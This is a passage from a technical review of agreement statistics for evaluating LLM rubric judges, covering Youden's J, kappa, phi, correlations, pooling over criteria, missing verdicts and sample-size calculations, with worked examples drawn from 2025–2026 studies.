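That condition often fails. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems with known answers and then judge each other's solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models made surface errors such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. TPRs were also higher on easier problems. Judges often solved the problem themselves for comparison, and on hard problems they more often got a wrong answer and then rejected a correct solution.

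A drop in TNR that large could make equally accurate models appear to differ. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both. If the judge's TNR is 0.68 for one model and 0.17 for the other, their measured accuracies would be 67% and 87%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of correcting such a comparison with a single set of error rates. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and Gemma 4 31B judged whether their answers were correct. In biology, the judge's J was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's, but in mathematics it was 0.64 and 0.67.

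| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.038 | −0.115 |
| Line inverted with shared error rates | −0.057 | −0.218 |
| Line inverted with separate error rates | −0.008 | −0.066 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | −0.008 | +0.137 |

In biology, the shared correction was further from the true difference than the raw verdicts were, and its 95% interval, from −0.341 to −0.117, fell entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate error rates gave an interval from −0.641 to +0.346, too wide to be useful. The shared correction also had the wrong sign in mathematics, with an interval that excluded zero, although the judge's two J values were not distinguishable. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each model compared before trusting any corrected figure.

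These experiments used questions with right answers, and rubric criteria may behave differently. The concern still applies to rubrics, since a stronger model can write a response that seems to meet a criterion but doesn't. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes stable error rates.

### The evidence for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues support their argument with two cases and a simulation. The first case is the earlier safety example, in which the judge that caught fewer violations but raised fewer false alarms scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1. The other judge scored higher on J, 0.61 to 0.49.

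In the second case, 200 of 1,000 responses were positive. The first judge correctly identified 40 of them with no false positives, and the second identified 50 with 20 false positives. The first judge has higher accuracy (0.84 versus 0.83), but the second has higher balanced accuracy (0.61 versus 0.60).

The paper treats the judge with the higher J as the correct choice in both cases, but it did not test which judge ranked models better. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the two safety judges would need almost the same number of verdicts, within 2%, to detect a small difference between models with violation rates near 8.3%. In the second case, the judge with the higher J would need about a third more verdicts than the other judge, because its false alarms add noise. The cases show that the statistics disagree, but they don't establish that balanced accuracy picks the better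 judge.

The simulation tests how well judges rank models. Each of its 100,000 scenarios has three judges and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. Every judge measures every model's violation rate, and the best judge is the one that orders the most pairs of models correctly. Separately, each statistic selects a judge using a labelled sample.

| Statistic used to select the judge | Selected the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
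|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Raw accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The loss is the drop in the share of pairs ordered correctly, so choosing by F1 instead of balanced accuracy would misorder about six more pairs in every hundred. Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when Collot and colleagues varied the sample sizes and the share of violations in the labelled sample. (The main text describes 200 responses per model and 800 labels, the appendix 2,000 of each, for the same table.)

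The simulated judges are unlike real ones. Their TPRs and FPRs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so half of the judges are worse than guessing, and seven scenarios in eight contain at least one such judge. Only about 17% have a J as high as 0.41, the lowest among Ren's five models. The simulation therefore tests, in large part, how well a statistic avoids very bad judges. Researchers usually choose among several decent ones, and the percentages may not apply to that choice. The simulation also gives each judge the same error rates on all five models.

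Rubrics usually have more met criteria than unmet ones. Balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and raw accuracy don't depend on which class is positive, so their results also apply to met rates from 50% to 99%, with "not met" treated as the violation. The F1 figure is then the F1 for "not met", which few papers report.

### Whether kappa measures the wrong quantity

The simulation did not include kappa, alpha or phi, so the case against them relies on argument. Collot and colleagues reject kappa and alpha for three reasons: both statistics measure consistency between raters when the goal is accuracy against the truth, their correction for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, and they depend on prevalence.

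The first reason has some force against alpha, which treats judge and expert as interchangeable, but much less against kappa. By the formula in the previous section, kappa is J multiplied by a positive factor that depends on the two met rates. This factor is 1 when the expert's met rate is 50%, so at that rate judges A and B have kappas equal to their J values, 0.55 and 0.75.

The second reason would also count against J, which is balanced accuracy corrected for chance. Subtracting the 0.5 expected from guessing and dividing by the remaining 0.5 gives J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

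Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, places Cohen's kappa and Youden's J in one family of weighted kappas. Each member gives false negatives a weight r, between 0 and 1, and false positives a weight of 1 − r. Cohen's kappa has r = 0.5, so it weights the two errors equally. J has r = 1 − m, where m is the met rate, so at a met rate of 90% one wrongly credited criterion counts as much as nine wrongly rejected ones.

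The strongest of the three objections is that kappa depends on prevalence. A kappa measured on one model's responses will not apply to a model with a different met rate, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Chicco and colleagues generally prefer a correlation coefficient to J, but they recommend J for comparing classifiers tested on different datasets.

### The cost of each kind of error

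Youden wrote that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits points out that this is true only when the two classes are the same size. J weights the two error *rates* equally, so a single mistake counts for more in the smaller class.

Judge B avoids 30 of judge A's false credits but wrongly rejects 90 more criteria, so B is better only if a false credit does more than three times as much harm as a false rejection. Accuracy weights the two errors equally, while J, in this sample, weights a false credit nine times as heavily. On a rubric with a 50% met rate, J would also weight them equally. Smits doubts that anyone's priorities change with prevalence like this, and gives the example of an oncologist, who would hardly judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men.

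J's weights are better justified for comparing models, because they follow from the slope of the line and don't depend on anyone's view of which mistake is worse. They are harder to defend when individual verdicts matter. In an example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels 90% of 100,000 positive cases and nine of ten negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9, yet only 9 of its 10,009 negative verdicts are correct. A rubric judge with those results would be useless for telling a writer which criteria a draft had failed.

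### Errors in the expert labels

J is independent of the met rate only if the expert is always right. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that was right on 80% of cases in each class (J = 0.60) and scored it against reference labels that were wrong 10% of the time.

On a rubric with 900 met criteria and 100 unmet ones, an expert with that error rate would label 90 of the met criteria "not met" and correctly label 90 of the unmet ones, so half of the "not met" labels would be wrong. If the judge's mistakes were independent of the expert's, its measured TNR would be 0.50 and its measured J 0.29. If the judge repeated every one of the expert's mistakes, as might happen when both overlook the same detail, its measured J would be 0.83. The judge's true J is 0.60 in both cases, and you can't tell from the measured J alone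 whether it is too low or too high.

Balanced accuracy also gives unmet criteria half the weight, however few there are, so it is noisy when nearly all criteria are met. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry data, it seems that only two of the 29 answers sampled for one criterion failed to meet it. A different verdict on either answer would have changed J by 0.5 and accuracy by about 0.03.

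## Correlation between verdicts and between rubric scores

Kappa favours judge A and Youden's J favours judge B. Correlation coefficients, which many papers report as well, put the two judges level. A correlation measures how closely two variables rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. With "met" coded as 1 and "not met" as 0, the ordinary Pearson correlation between judge and expert is

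phi = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FN)(FP + TN)(TP + FP)(FN + TN)]

Judge A's phi is 49,500 ÷ 91,966 = 0.538, and judge B's is 67,500 ÷ 125,275 = 0.539. In machine learning, phi is also called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing between correlation methods, proves that Pearson's correlation equals phi whenever both raters use both verdicts. Swapping the labels for one rater reverses phi's sign, but swapping them for both leaves it unchanged, so phi, unlike F1, doesn't depend on which class is positive.

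### Spearman and Kendall

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. The expert's 100 "not met" verdicts tie for ranks 1 to 100, so each gets the average, 50.5, and each of the 900 "met" verdicts gets 550.5. Judge A's "not met" and "met" verdicts get ranks of 53 and 553. In both cases the ranks are the original zeros and ones multiplied by 500, plus a constant. Neither operation changes Pearson's correlation, so Spearman's is also 0.538.

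Kendall's tau compares pairs of verdicts. A pair is concordant if both raters mark the same one "met" and the other "not met", and discordant if they choose opposite ones. Judge A has 855 × 60 = 51,300 concordant pairs, each made of a true positive and a true negative, and 45 × 40 = 1,800 discordant ones. In every other pair, at least one rater gave the same verdict twice. The version called tau-b allows for these ties by counting only the pairs that each rater separates, which is 900 × 100 for the expert and 895 × 105 for judge A:

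tau-b = (51,300 − 1,800) ÷ √(90,000 × 93,975) = 0.538

This is phi again. Dividing by all 499,500 pairs, as the uncorrected tau does, would give 0.10.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) set out these identities for researchers who test LLM judges in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*. A paper that lists Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and MCC for binary verdicts is reporting the same piece of evidence four times. The coefficients differ on graded or continuous scores, so reporting more than one can be informative there.

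### Phi, J and kappa

Phi has a simple relationship to J. Let m be the expert's met rate and q the judge's. The share of criteria that both raters mark "met" exceeds the share expected by chance by m(1 − m)J, as in the derivation of kappa. That excess is the covariance of the two sets of verdicts. Pearson's formula divides it by the two standard deviations, √[m(1 − m)] and √[q(1 − q)], which gives

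phi = J × √[m(1 − m) ÷ (q(1 − q))]

Judge A's met rate is close to the expert's, so the square root is 0.98 and phi is only slightly below J. Judge B's met rate is 77.5%, so its verdicts vary more than the expert's. The square root is 0.72, so a J of 0.75 gives a phi of 0.54.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's met rate | 89.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 |
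| Phi | 0.54 | 0.54 | undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0 |

Another way to write phi explains the tie. Its square is J multiplied by a matching quantity for precision:

phi² = J × (precision for "met" + precision for "not met" − 1)

The second factor is 0.53 for A and 0.39 for B. B is better at recognising unmet criteria, but only 40% of its "not met" verdicts are right, and for these two judges the effects cancel. Phi's sensitivity to precision is an argument for using it. The classifier from Chicco and colleagues has a balanced accuracy of 0.9 but a phi of only 0.03, because almost all of its negative verdicts were wrong.

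Kappa and phi have the same numerator, m(1 − m)J. Kappa divides it by the ordinary average of the chance rates of the two kinds of disagreement, m(1 − q) and q(1 − m), and phi divides it by their geometric mean. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric mean, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. The two are equal when the raters have the same met rate, or when J is 0 and both raters use both verdicts. For judge B, the chance rates are 0.2025 and 0.0775. Their ordinary average is 0.140 and their geometric mean is 0.125, so the numerator of 0.0675 gives a kappa of 0.48 and a phi of 0.54.

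Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa alongside phi because the gap between them indicates how far the judge's met rate has drifted from the human's. The gap is an awkward measure of drift because it also depends on the expert's met rate. B's 12.5-point difference makes kappa 11% lower than phi, but the same difference would make it only 3% lower if the expert's met rate were 50%. The gap also doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. Reporting the two met rates shows both the size and the direction of the drift.

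Phi also penalises strictness. If a judge marks 77.5% of criteria as met and the expert marks 90%, phi cannot exceed 0.62, even if all the judge's "met" verdicts are correct.

### When phi is undefined

Judge C never gives a "not met" verdict, so its verdicts have no variance and the correlation formula gives 0 ÷ 0. The same thing can happen when agreement is perfect. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two annotators both gave all 28 issues the top mark of 5 on one scale, so their correlation was undefined.

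Undefined values can distort an average over criteria. In the *Autorubric* chemistry data from Rao and Callison-Burch, kappa was 0 on two of the six criteria for one question, apparently because one rater gave the same verdict every time. Phi would be undefined on those two criteria, and leaving them out raises the mean kappa from 0.26 to 0.39. A judge could therefore improve its average phi by answering "met" every time on its hardest criteria.

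### A checklist for reporting

Rao and Callison-Burch also surveyed how 24 papers on language-model judges report agreement. The papers seldom explained how they handled ties, unreadable outputs or "cannot assess" verdicts from the judge, although these choices affect the results. In one worked example, a judge and a human each give 100 verdicts, 20 of which are "cannot assess".

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Cases | Accuracy | Kappa |
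|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the case if either rater abstains | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The first row covers only the cases that both raters were willing to judge, which may be the easier ones. The identities above don't hold with a third label, so Pearson's and Spearman's correlations generally differ.

Their checklist has eleven items, given here in shortened form.

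1. Name the scale: binary verdicts, pairwise preferences, ordered grades, continuous scores, or labels that include an abstention.
2. For binary verdicts, report at most one of Pearson, Spearman, tau-b, phi and MCC.
3. Report accuracy together with kappa.
4. Give the two-by-two table, or at least precision and recall.
5. Give the counts for criteria on which either rater never varied, and mark the coefficient as not available.
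6. State the treatment of abstentions, ties and invalid outputs.
7. Report how often each of these occurred.
8. When excluding abstentions, report the share of cases that remain.
9. With three or more labels, state how much each kind of disagreement counts.
10. State whether the figure pools all verdicts, averages over criteria or compares whole responses.
11. For a panel of judges, report one statistic for agreement among them and a separate table for each judge.

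The fourth item is the most useful, because a reader can compute every binary statistic discussed so far from the four counts. The last item treats Krippendorff's alpha and the average phi between judges as practically the same number, which is true only when the judges have similar met rates. For example, a panel of judge B and the expert would have an alpha of 0.47 and a phi of 0.54.

Han and Kim followed the checklist in their study of rubric editing and chose different statistics for binary and graded scales.

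### Correlation between rubric scores

Researchers also correlate the judge's rubric score for each response with the expert's. Unlike binary verdicts, scores can all shift by a constant, and this doesn't change their correlation. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, points out that two annotators can be perfectly correlated even though one always scores higher. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations in the *Autorubric* paper, Gemini 3 Flash scored responses 0.17 too high on average, but its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores.

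A constant shift does no harm when the scores are used only to compare responses or models, but real shifts are often uneven. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge three research agents on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 binary criteria. Gemini's average scores were higher than Claude's by 0.15 for OpenAI's agent, 0.12 for Google's and 0.04 for xAI's, so OpenAI's lead over xAI was 0.15 with Gemini as the judge and 0.04 with Claude.

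Comparing a correlation with alpha can show whether judges differ mainly because some are consistently stricter than others. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had three judges score 200 samples for each of several measures. If the judges had differed mainly in strictness, their rank correlations would have been well above alpha, which is also lowered by differences in level. The two were nearly identical, so the judges must have ordered the samples differently on the measures with low agreement.

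Score correlation can also rank judges differently from verdict accuracy, because a score depends on how errors combine within a response. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and a judge wrongly credits two of them on every response. Its accuracy is 80% and every score is 0.2 too high, but its correlation with the expert's scores is 1. A second judge makes the same two errors on only half of the responses, chosen at random. Its accuracy is 90%, but its errors add noise to the scores. If the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, this noise lowers the correlation to 0.71. A judge that wrongly credits one criterion and wrongly rejects another on every response also has a correlation of 1, because the two errors cancel.

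The scoring formula also affects how well scores correlate with expert judgments. For *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues compared scores with independent expert assessments of 72 reports, written by six agents on 12 cases. They varied how the judge's verdicts combined into a score but kept the verdicts, and therefore verdict-level agreement, fixed. For breadth of coverage, the Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.78 for the final formula and 0.59 for one of the simpler alternatives.

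### Differences between prompts

A judge's scores can correlate highly with an expert's because both are lower on harder prompts, even if the judge can't tell a better response to a prompt from a worse one. In the next table, an expert and two hypothetical judges score three responses to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Expert | Judge D | Judge E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
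| Medium | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Easy | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Correlation over all nine responses | | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Correlation within each prompt | | −1 | 1 |

Judge D gets the order wrong on every prompt but has a correlation of 0.80 over the nine responses. Judge E orders the responses correctly on every prompt, but its overall correlation is 0.32 because it misses the differences in difficulty between prompts.

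If differences between prompts make up the same share b of the variance in both sets of scores, the overall correlation is

b × (correlation between prompt averages) + (1 − b) × (correlation between deviations from those averages)

For judge D, b is 0.9, so the correlation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80. The more the prompts differ in difficulty, the less the overall figure depends on the order of responses to the same prompt. Choosing the best of several answers depends on that order, as do training methods that compare responses within a group.

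### Within-prompt correlation and ties

A within-prompt correlation measures the ordering directly. For each prompt, researchers correlate the judge's scores with the expert's over the responses to that prompt, then average the correlations over prompts.

In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) compare their own rubric judge with others by grouping judgments by prompt and criterion, so that one group might contain 16 summaries of the same news article scored for coherence. They compute Spearman's correlation and tau-b between the human and judge scores in each group, then average the correlations within each criterion and average the criterion results within each category. They skip groups with fewer than three responses and groups in which either the human or the judge gave every response the same score. The same method works for whole rubric scores, with one group per prompt.

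Skipping a group is reasonable if the human scores are all equal, because there is no ranking to recover. If only the judge's scores are equal, the judge has failed to distinguish responses that people scored differently, and skipping the group hides that failure. Counting the correlation in such groups as zero, or at least reporting how many there were, would be fairer.

Ties are common in rubric scores because a short rubric allows few different totals. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses tau-b in the form

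tau-b = (C − D) ÷ √[(C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ)]

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and Tₓ and Tᵧ are the numbers of pairs that only one of the two rankings ties. Suppose an expert scores four responses 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, and a judge scores them 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Three pairs are concordant and none discordant. The expert alone ties one pair and the judge alone ties two, so tau-b is 3 ÷ √(4 × 5) = 0.67, even though the judge never reverses the expert's order.

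Some papers instead report the share of correctly ordered pairs, which is easier to understand but depends even more on the treatment of ties. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules. The first counts a tie as correct only if both raters give the two items equal scores, so this judge gets 3 out of 6, or 50%. The second leaves out pairs that are tied in the reference and gives half credit when the judge ties the rest, so this judge gets 4 out of 5, or 80%.

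### Evidence that the levels diverge

Xie and colleagues found that one judge can be better than another on single criteria but worse on whole responses. Their judges are probes, small classifiers that use the internal activations of a language model (here Qwen3-1.7B) to estimate the probability that a response meets a criterion. They trained one probe on science rubrics and another on medical rubrics, then tested both probes on 100 questions from each field. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels.

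| Training rubrics | Test rubrics | Macro-F1 | Correlation of scores | Mean absolute error of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Medicine | 0.782 | 0.620 | 0.140 |
| Science | Medicine | 0.718 | 0.789 | 0.091 |
| Science | Science | 0.754 | 0.720 | 0.187 |
| Medicine | Science | 0.702 | 0.580 | 0.240 |

On medical rubrics, the medicine-trained probe has the higher macro-F1, but the science-trained probe's scores are closer to GPT-4o's and correlate better with them. Someone choosing by macro-F1 would therefore pick the probe with the less accurate scores. On science rubrics, the science-trained probe is better on every measure.

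Part of the reversal may come from the cut-offs that turn the probes' probabilities into "met" or "not met". Macro-F1 depends on these cut-offs, and each probe's cut-off came from questions in its own training field. The rubric scores use the probabilities directly, so a badly placed cut-off would lower the science-trained probe's macro-F1 on medicine without affecting its scores. The sample is also fairly small. With 100 independent responses, the 95% intervals would be about 0.48 to 0.73 for a correlation of 0.62 and 0.70 to 0.85 for one of 0.79. These correlations also pool responses to different questions, so they don't show how well either probe ranks answers to the same question.

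The ResearcherBench data allow that comparison, but between two judges rather than between a judge and an expert. For each research agent, Rao and Callison-Burch correlated the two judges' scores over the 65 questions. The Spearman correlations were 0.54, 0.71 and 0.82, so the judges largely agreed on which questions were hard for a given agent. Rao and Callison-Burch also correlated the judges' scores across the three agents within each question. The mean correlation was 0.433 over the 61 questions where it was defined, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.58.

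The two judges, Claude and Gemini, put all three agents in the same order on 15 of the 65 questions (23%), compared with about 17% expected for random orders without ties. They agreed on the best agent 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Averaged over the questions, both judges ranked Google's agent first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third. Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with Claude as judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini (p = 0.219).

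Correlation can be lower within questions even if judges' errors are no larger there. If three agents write answers of similar quality, small errors can change the order of the answers, whereas the same errors hardly matter when comparing an easy question with a hard one. Still, a judge has to detect those small differences when it compares answers to the same question.

Paramasivam and Rajkumar report that two measures ranked three judges in opposite orders on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners that trained raters scored on five levels. Qwen3-8B matched the raters' exact level most often, followed by RubriX and then Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option. Jev was best at ordering essays on the same topic, followed by RubriX and then Qwen3-8B. This can happen because a judge that always scores one level too high still puts the essays in the right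 order.

None of the three judges could reliably order answers to the same legal task on JudgmentBench, which has labels from practising lawyers. Their average Spearman correlations were at most 0.068. But on the items about the number of errors, RubriX was within one level of the lawyers 96.4% of the time. Those items have only four levels (no errors, one, a few or many), so a judge that always answered "one" would be within one level of every label except "many".

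## Pooled criteria, small samples and experts who disagree

A correlation over many prompts can be high even when a judge cannot rank the answers to any single prompt. Pooling verdicts on different criteria causes a similar problem. Suppose an expert checks 100 responses on two criteria and finds that 95 meet the first but only 5 meet the second. Suppose also that a judge, without reading the responses, always answers "met" on the first criterion and "not met" on the second.

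| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's "met" labels | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Judge's "met" verdicts | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Half of the pooled labels are "met", so the expected agreement is 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.95 gives a kappa of 0.90. But 95 of the 100 "met" labels come from the first criterion and 95 of the 100 "not met" labels come from the second, so knowing the criterion is usually enough to guess the label. The judge gives all 100 responses the same rubric score, so its scores don't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

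Calculating kappa for each response and averaging the results doesn't help. If the two criteria are independent, about 90% of the responses meet the first and fail the second. The judge gets both verdicts right on each of those, for a kappa of 1, and the average over all responses is again about 0.90. Calculating kappa for each criterion and averaging gives the correct answer of zero, because each kappa compares different responses on the same criterion.

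A kappa for one criterion is often imprecise, as the chemistry answers showed. One remedy is to add up the numerators and denominators of kappa before dividing:

combined kappa = sum of n(pₒ − pₑ) ÷ sum of n(1 − pₑ)

Both sums run over the criteria, and n is the number of verdicts on each criterion. The judge in the example scores zero. Criteria with few verdicts have little influence. Pooling is still fine for counting how many verdicts are wrong.

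Criteria in real rubrics differ less than these two. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, which criterion is being judged explains 15.8% of the variance in the physicians' labels. A judge that marked "met" at random, at each criterion's own met rate, would therefore have a pooled kappa of about 0.16 but a kappa of about zero on every criterion.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* reports a pooled macro-F1 of 0.930 for its judge on 1,296 verdicts. The judge scored lower on five of the six criterion types, and the unweighted average over the six is 0.90. Met rates differ widely between types because the evaluated models usually picked out the relevant facts in a laboratory report but seldom named the evidence behind their advice.

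Most rubrics are specific to one prompt, so comparing responses on the same criterion requires labels on several responses to each prompt. Hisada and colleagues had physicians mark one response per case, so most criteria have a single final label. Their judges also see each criterion's weight, so a judge could raise pooled agreement just by assuming that responses have the listed merits and lack the listed faults.

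A baseline that doesn't read the responses helps reveal such shortcuts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) included one for HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies that people rated on graded scales. The baseline matched 60.0% of the labels, while Jev and three LLM judges matched between 39.2% and 54.6%.

### Constant criteria, faults and weights

If every response in the sample meets a criterion, there are no unmet labels, so TNR and J are undefined. Kappa is also undefined if the judge answers "met" every time, and zero if it ever answers "not met". Counting undefined values as 1 or 0 would raise or lower the judge's score because of which responses were sampled, not how well it judged them.

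The combined kappa makes this choice unnecessary. A criterion that both raters always mark "met" adds nothing to either sum. If the judge wrongly rejects it a few times, it adds only to the denominator, which lowers the result. Such criteria are still useful for estimating the TPR, but a report should include how many there are, because they provide no evidence that the judge can recognise a failure.

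Criteria that describe faults complicate pooling further, because good responses meet few of them. Suppose the second criterion in the example describes a fault, and a researcher rewords it so that "met" means the fault is absent. The met rate is now 95% on both criteria, and the judge answers "met" every time. Its pooled kappa and J fall from 0.90 to 0, although it assesses the responses the same way and its accuracy is still 0.95. Reporting merits and faults separately avoids this dependence on wording.

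Some rubrics include the same requirement twice, awarding points for meeting it and deducting points for missing it. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric on leg cramps that awarded nine points for advising the user to seek care if the cramps persisted, and deducted nine for failing to. One misreading by the judge would count as two disagreements. Their reviewers deleted the duplicates. *LiveMedBench* generates both positive and negative criteria from physicians' advice, so its verdicts may overlap in the same way.

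Agreement statistics normally ignore criterion weights. In the bicarbonate rubric, a wrong verdict on the safe dose changes the score by 5/22, or 0.23, while a wrong verdict on the penalty changes it by 1/22, or 0.05. To account for this, researchers can weight each verdict by the absolute value of its criterion's weight, or measure the error in the rubric score. The second method separates two of Hisada and colleagues' judges that are almost tied on macro-F1. Qwen3.8-27B had a macro-F1 of 0.851 and a mean absolute error in case scores of 0.144, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.850 and an error of 0.187.

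### Missing verdicts

A judge sometimes returns output that a program cannot read, or declines to give a verdict. HealthBench's own code repeats the request until it gets a readable answer. Hisada and colleagues stop after ten retries, record the verdict as missing and leave that response out of the model's score. They decided in advance to reject any judge with more than 1% unreadable verdicts, but none of their nine candidates produced any on the physician-labelled set.

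Counting a missing verdict as "not met" can inflate the score when the criterion is a penalty. The bicarbonate response scored 7/22, or 0.32. If the judge had given no verdict on the penalty, counting it as "not met" would raise the score to 8/22, or 0.36. Dropping a criterion can also inflate the score, because it reduces the denominator. If the judge had given no verdict on the safe dose, dropping that criterion would give 7/17, or 0.41, even though the response recommends a dangerous dose.

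In the same study of rubric judges, Rao and Callison-Burch exclude missing verdicts from the agreement figures and compare two judges only on the criteria where both gave a verdict. This makes the comparison fair, but a judge can still look better by skipping hard cases. Reporting the range of possible results shows how much the missing verdicts could matter. If a judge answers on 80 of 100 unmet criteria and gets 48 right, its TNR is 0.60 on those 80. Over all 100, its TNR would be between 0.48 and 0.68, depending on how many of the 20 missing verdicts would have been right.

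### How many unmet labels are enough

The precision of a TNR depends on the number of unmet criteria in the sample. For independent verdicts, estimating it to within a margin d with 95% confidence takes about

n₀ = 1.96² × TNR × (1 − TNR) ÷ d²

unmet labels. A TNR of 0.60 and a margin of 0.05 require 3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.0025, or about 370. The total number of labels then depends on the met rate.

| Met rate | Labels for a margin of 0.10 | Labels for a margin of 0.05 |
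|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 | 740 |
| 77% | 400 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 920 | 3,700 |
| 95% | 1,800 | 7,400 |
| 99% | 9,200 | 37,000 |

In the running example, only 100 of the expert's 1,000 labels are "unmet", so judge A's TNR of 0.60 has an interval from about 0.50 to 0.70. Its TPR of 0.95 is based on the other 900 labels and has an interval of about ±0.014. Almost all the uncertainty in J therefore comes from the unmet criteria, and collecting more "met" labels would hardly reduce it.

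The formula fails for very small samples. If a sample has only two unmet answers and the judge misses both, as seems to have happened on one chemistry criterion, the formula gives a margin of zero, while an exact calculation gives an interval for the TNR from 0 to 0.84. Perfect results are also uncertain, since a judge that catches all 30 unmet criteria in a sample could still have an FPR of nearly 10%.

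*LiveMedBench* tested its judge on 292 criteria, so either the met or the unmet class had at most 146 labels. If the judge's true rate on that class were 0.60, the estimate would have a margin of error of at least 0.08.

### Oversampling unmet criteria

Researchers can save expert time by sampling a larger share of unmet criteria than the responses naturally contain. If they already have expert labels and draw 500 met and 500 unmet criteria at random, TPR, TNR, J and balanced accuracy will be right on average. Accuracy, F1, kappa, alpha and phi will be those for a 50% met rate, not the real one. Judge B's kappa would be 0.75 in that sample and 0.48 at the real met rate of 90%.

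Weighting the sampled criteria to match the real data fixes this. The real data contain 900 met and 100 unmet criteria, so each sampled met criterion counts as 900/500 = 1.8 and each sampled unmet one as 100/500 = 0.2. Judge B's expected counts of 425, 75, 50 and 450 become 765, 135, 10 and 90, as in the original table.

Researchers usually don't have the expert's labels yet, so they select criteria by the judge's verdicts instead. Suppose they ask an expert to check all 105 criteria that judge A rejected and a random 105 of the 895 it accepted. Judge A was right about 60 of the rejections. Among the accepted criteria, the expert would find about 100 that are met and 5 that are not. Without weights, judge A's TNR would be 60/65, or about 0.92, and its TPR 100/145, or about 0.69, which would make this lenient judge look strict. Weighting each accepted criterion in the sample by 895/105, or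 about 8.5, restores the true rates, apart from rounding.

This design also gains very little precision. The number of unmet criteria that judge A accepted is uncertain, and its estimate depends on about five cases, each counted 8.5 times. The standard error of the TNR is about 0.11, the same as for 210 criteria chosen at random. A stricter second judge's rejections are a better guide to which criteria are unmet. Judge B's 225 rejections include 90 of the 100 unmet criteria. To account for the other ten, the expert would still need to check a sample of the criteria that B accepted and give those cases larger weights.

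### Resampling whole responses

The calculations so far treat verdicts as independent, but verdicts on one response often share errors. A judge that misunderstands a response may get several of its criteria wrong. If each response has k verdicts and the correlation between errors within a response is ρ, the variance of the accuracy is larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 10 criteria per response and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,000 verdicts give about as much precision as 360 independent ones. Judge A's accuracy of 0.915 would have a margin of 0.029 instead of 0.017. The correlation affects the TNR most when a few poor responses contain most of the unmet criteria. If judge A's 100 unmet labels came from 20 responses with five each, the factor would be 1.8 and the TNR's margin would grow from 0.10 to 0.13.

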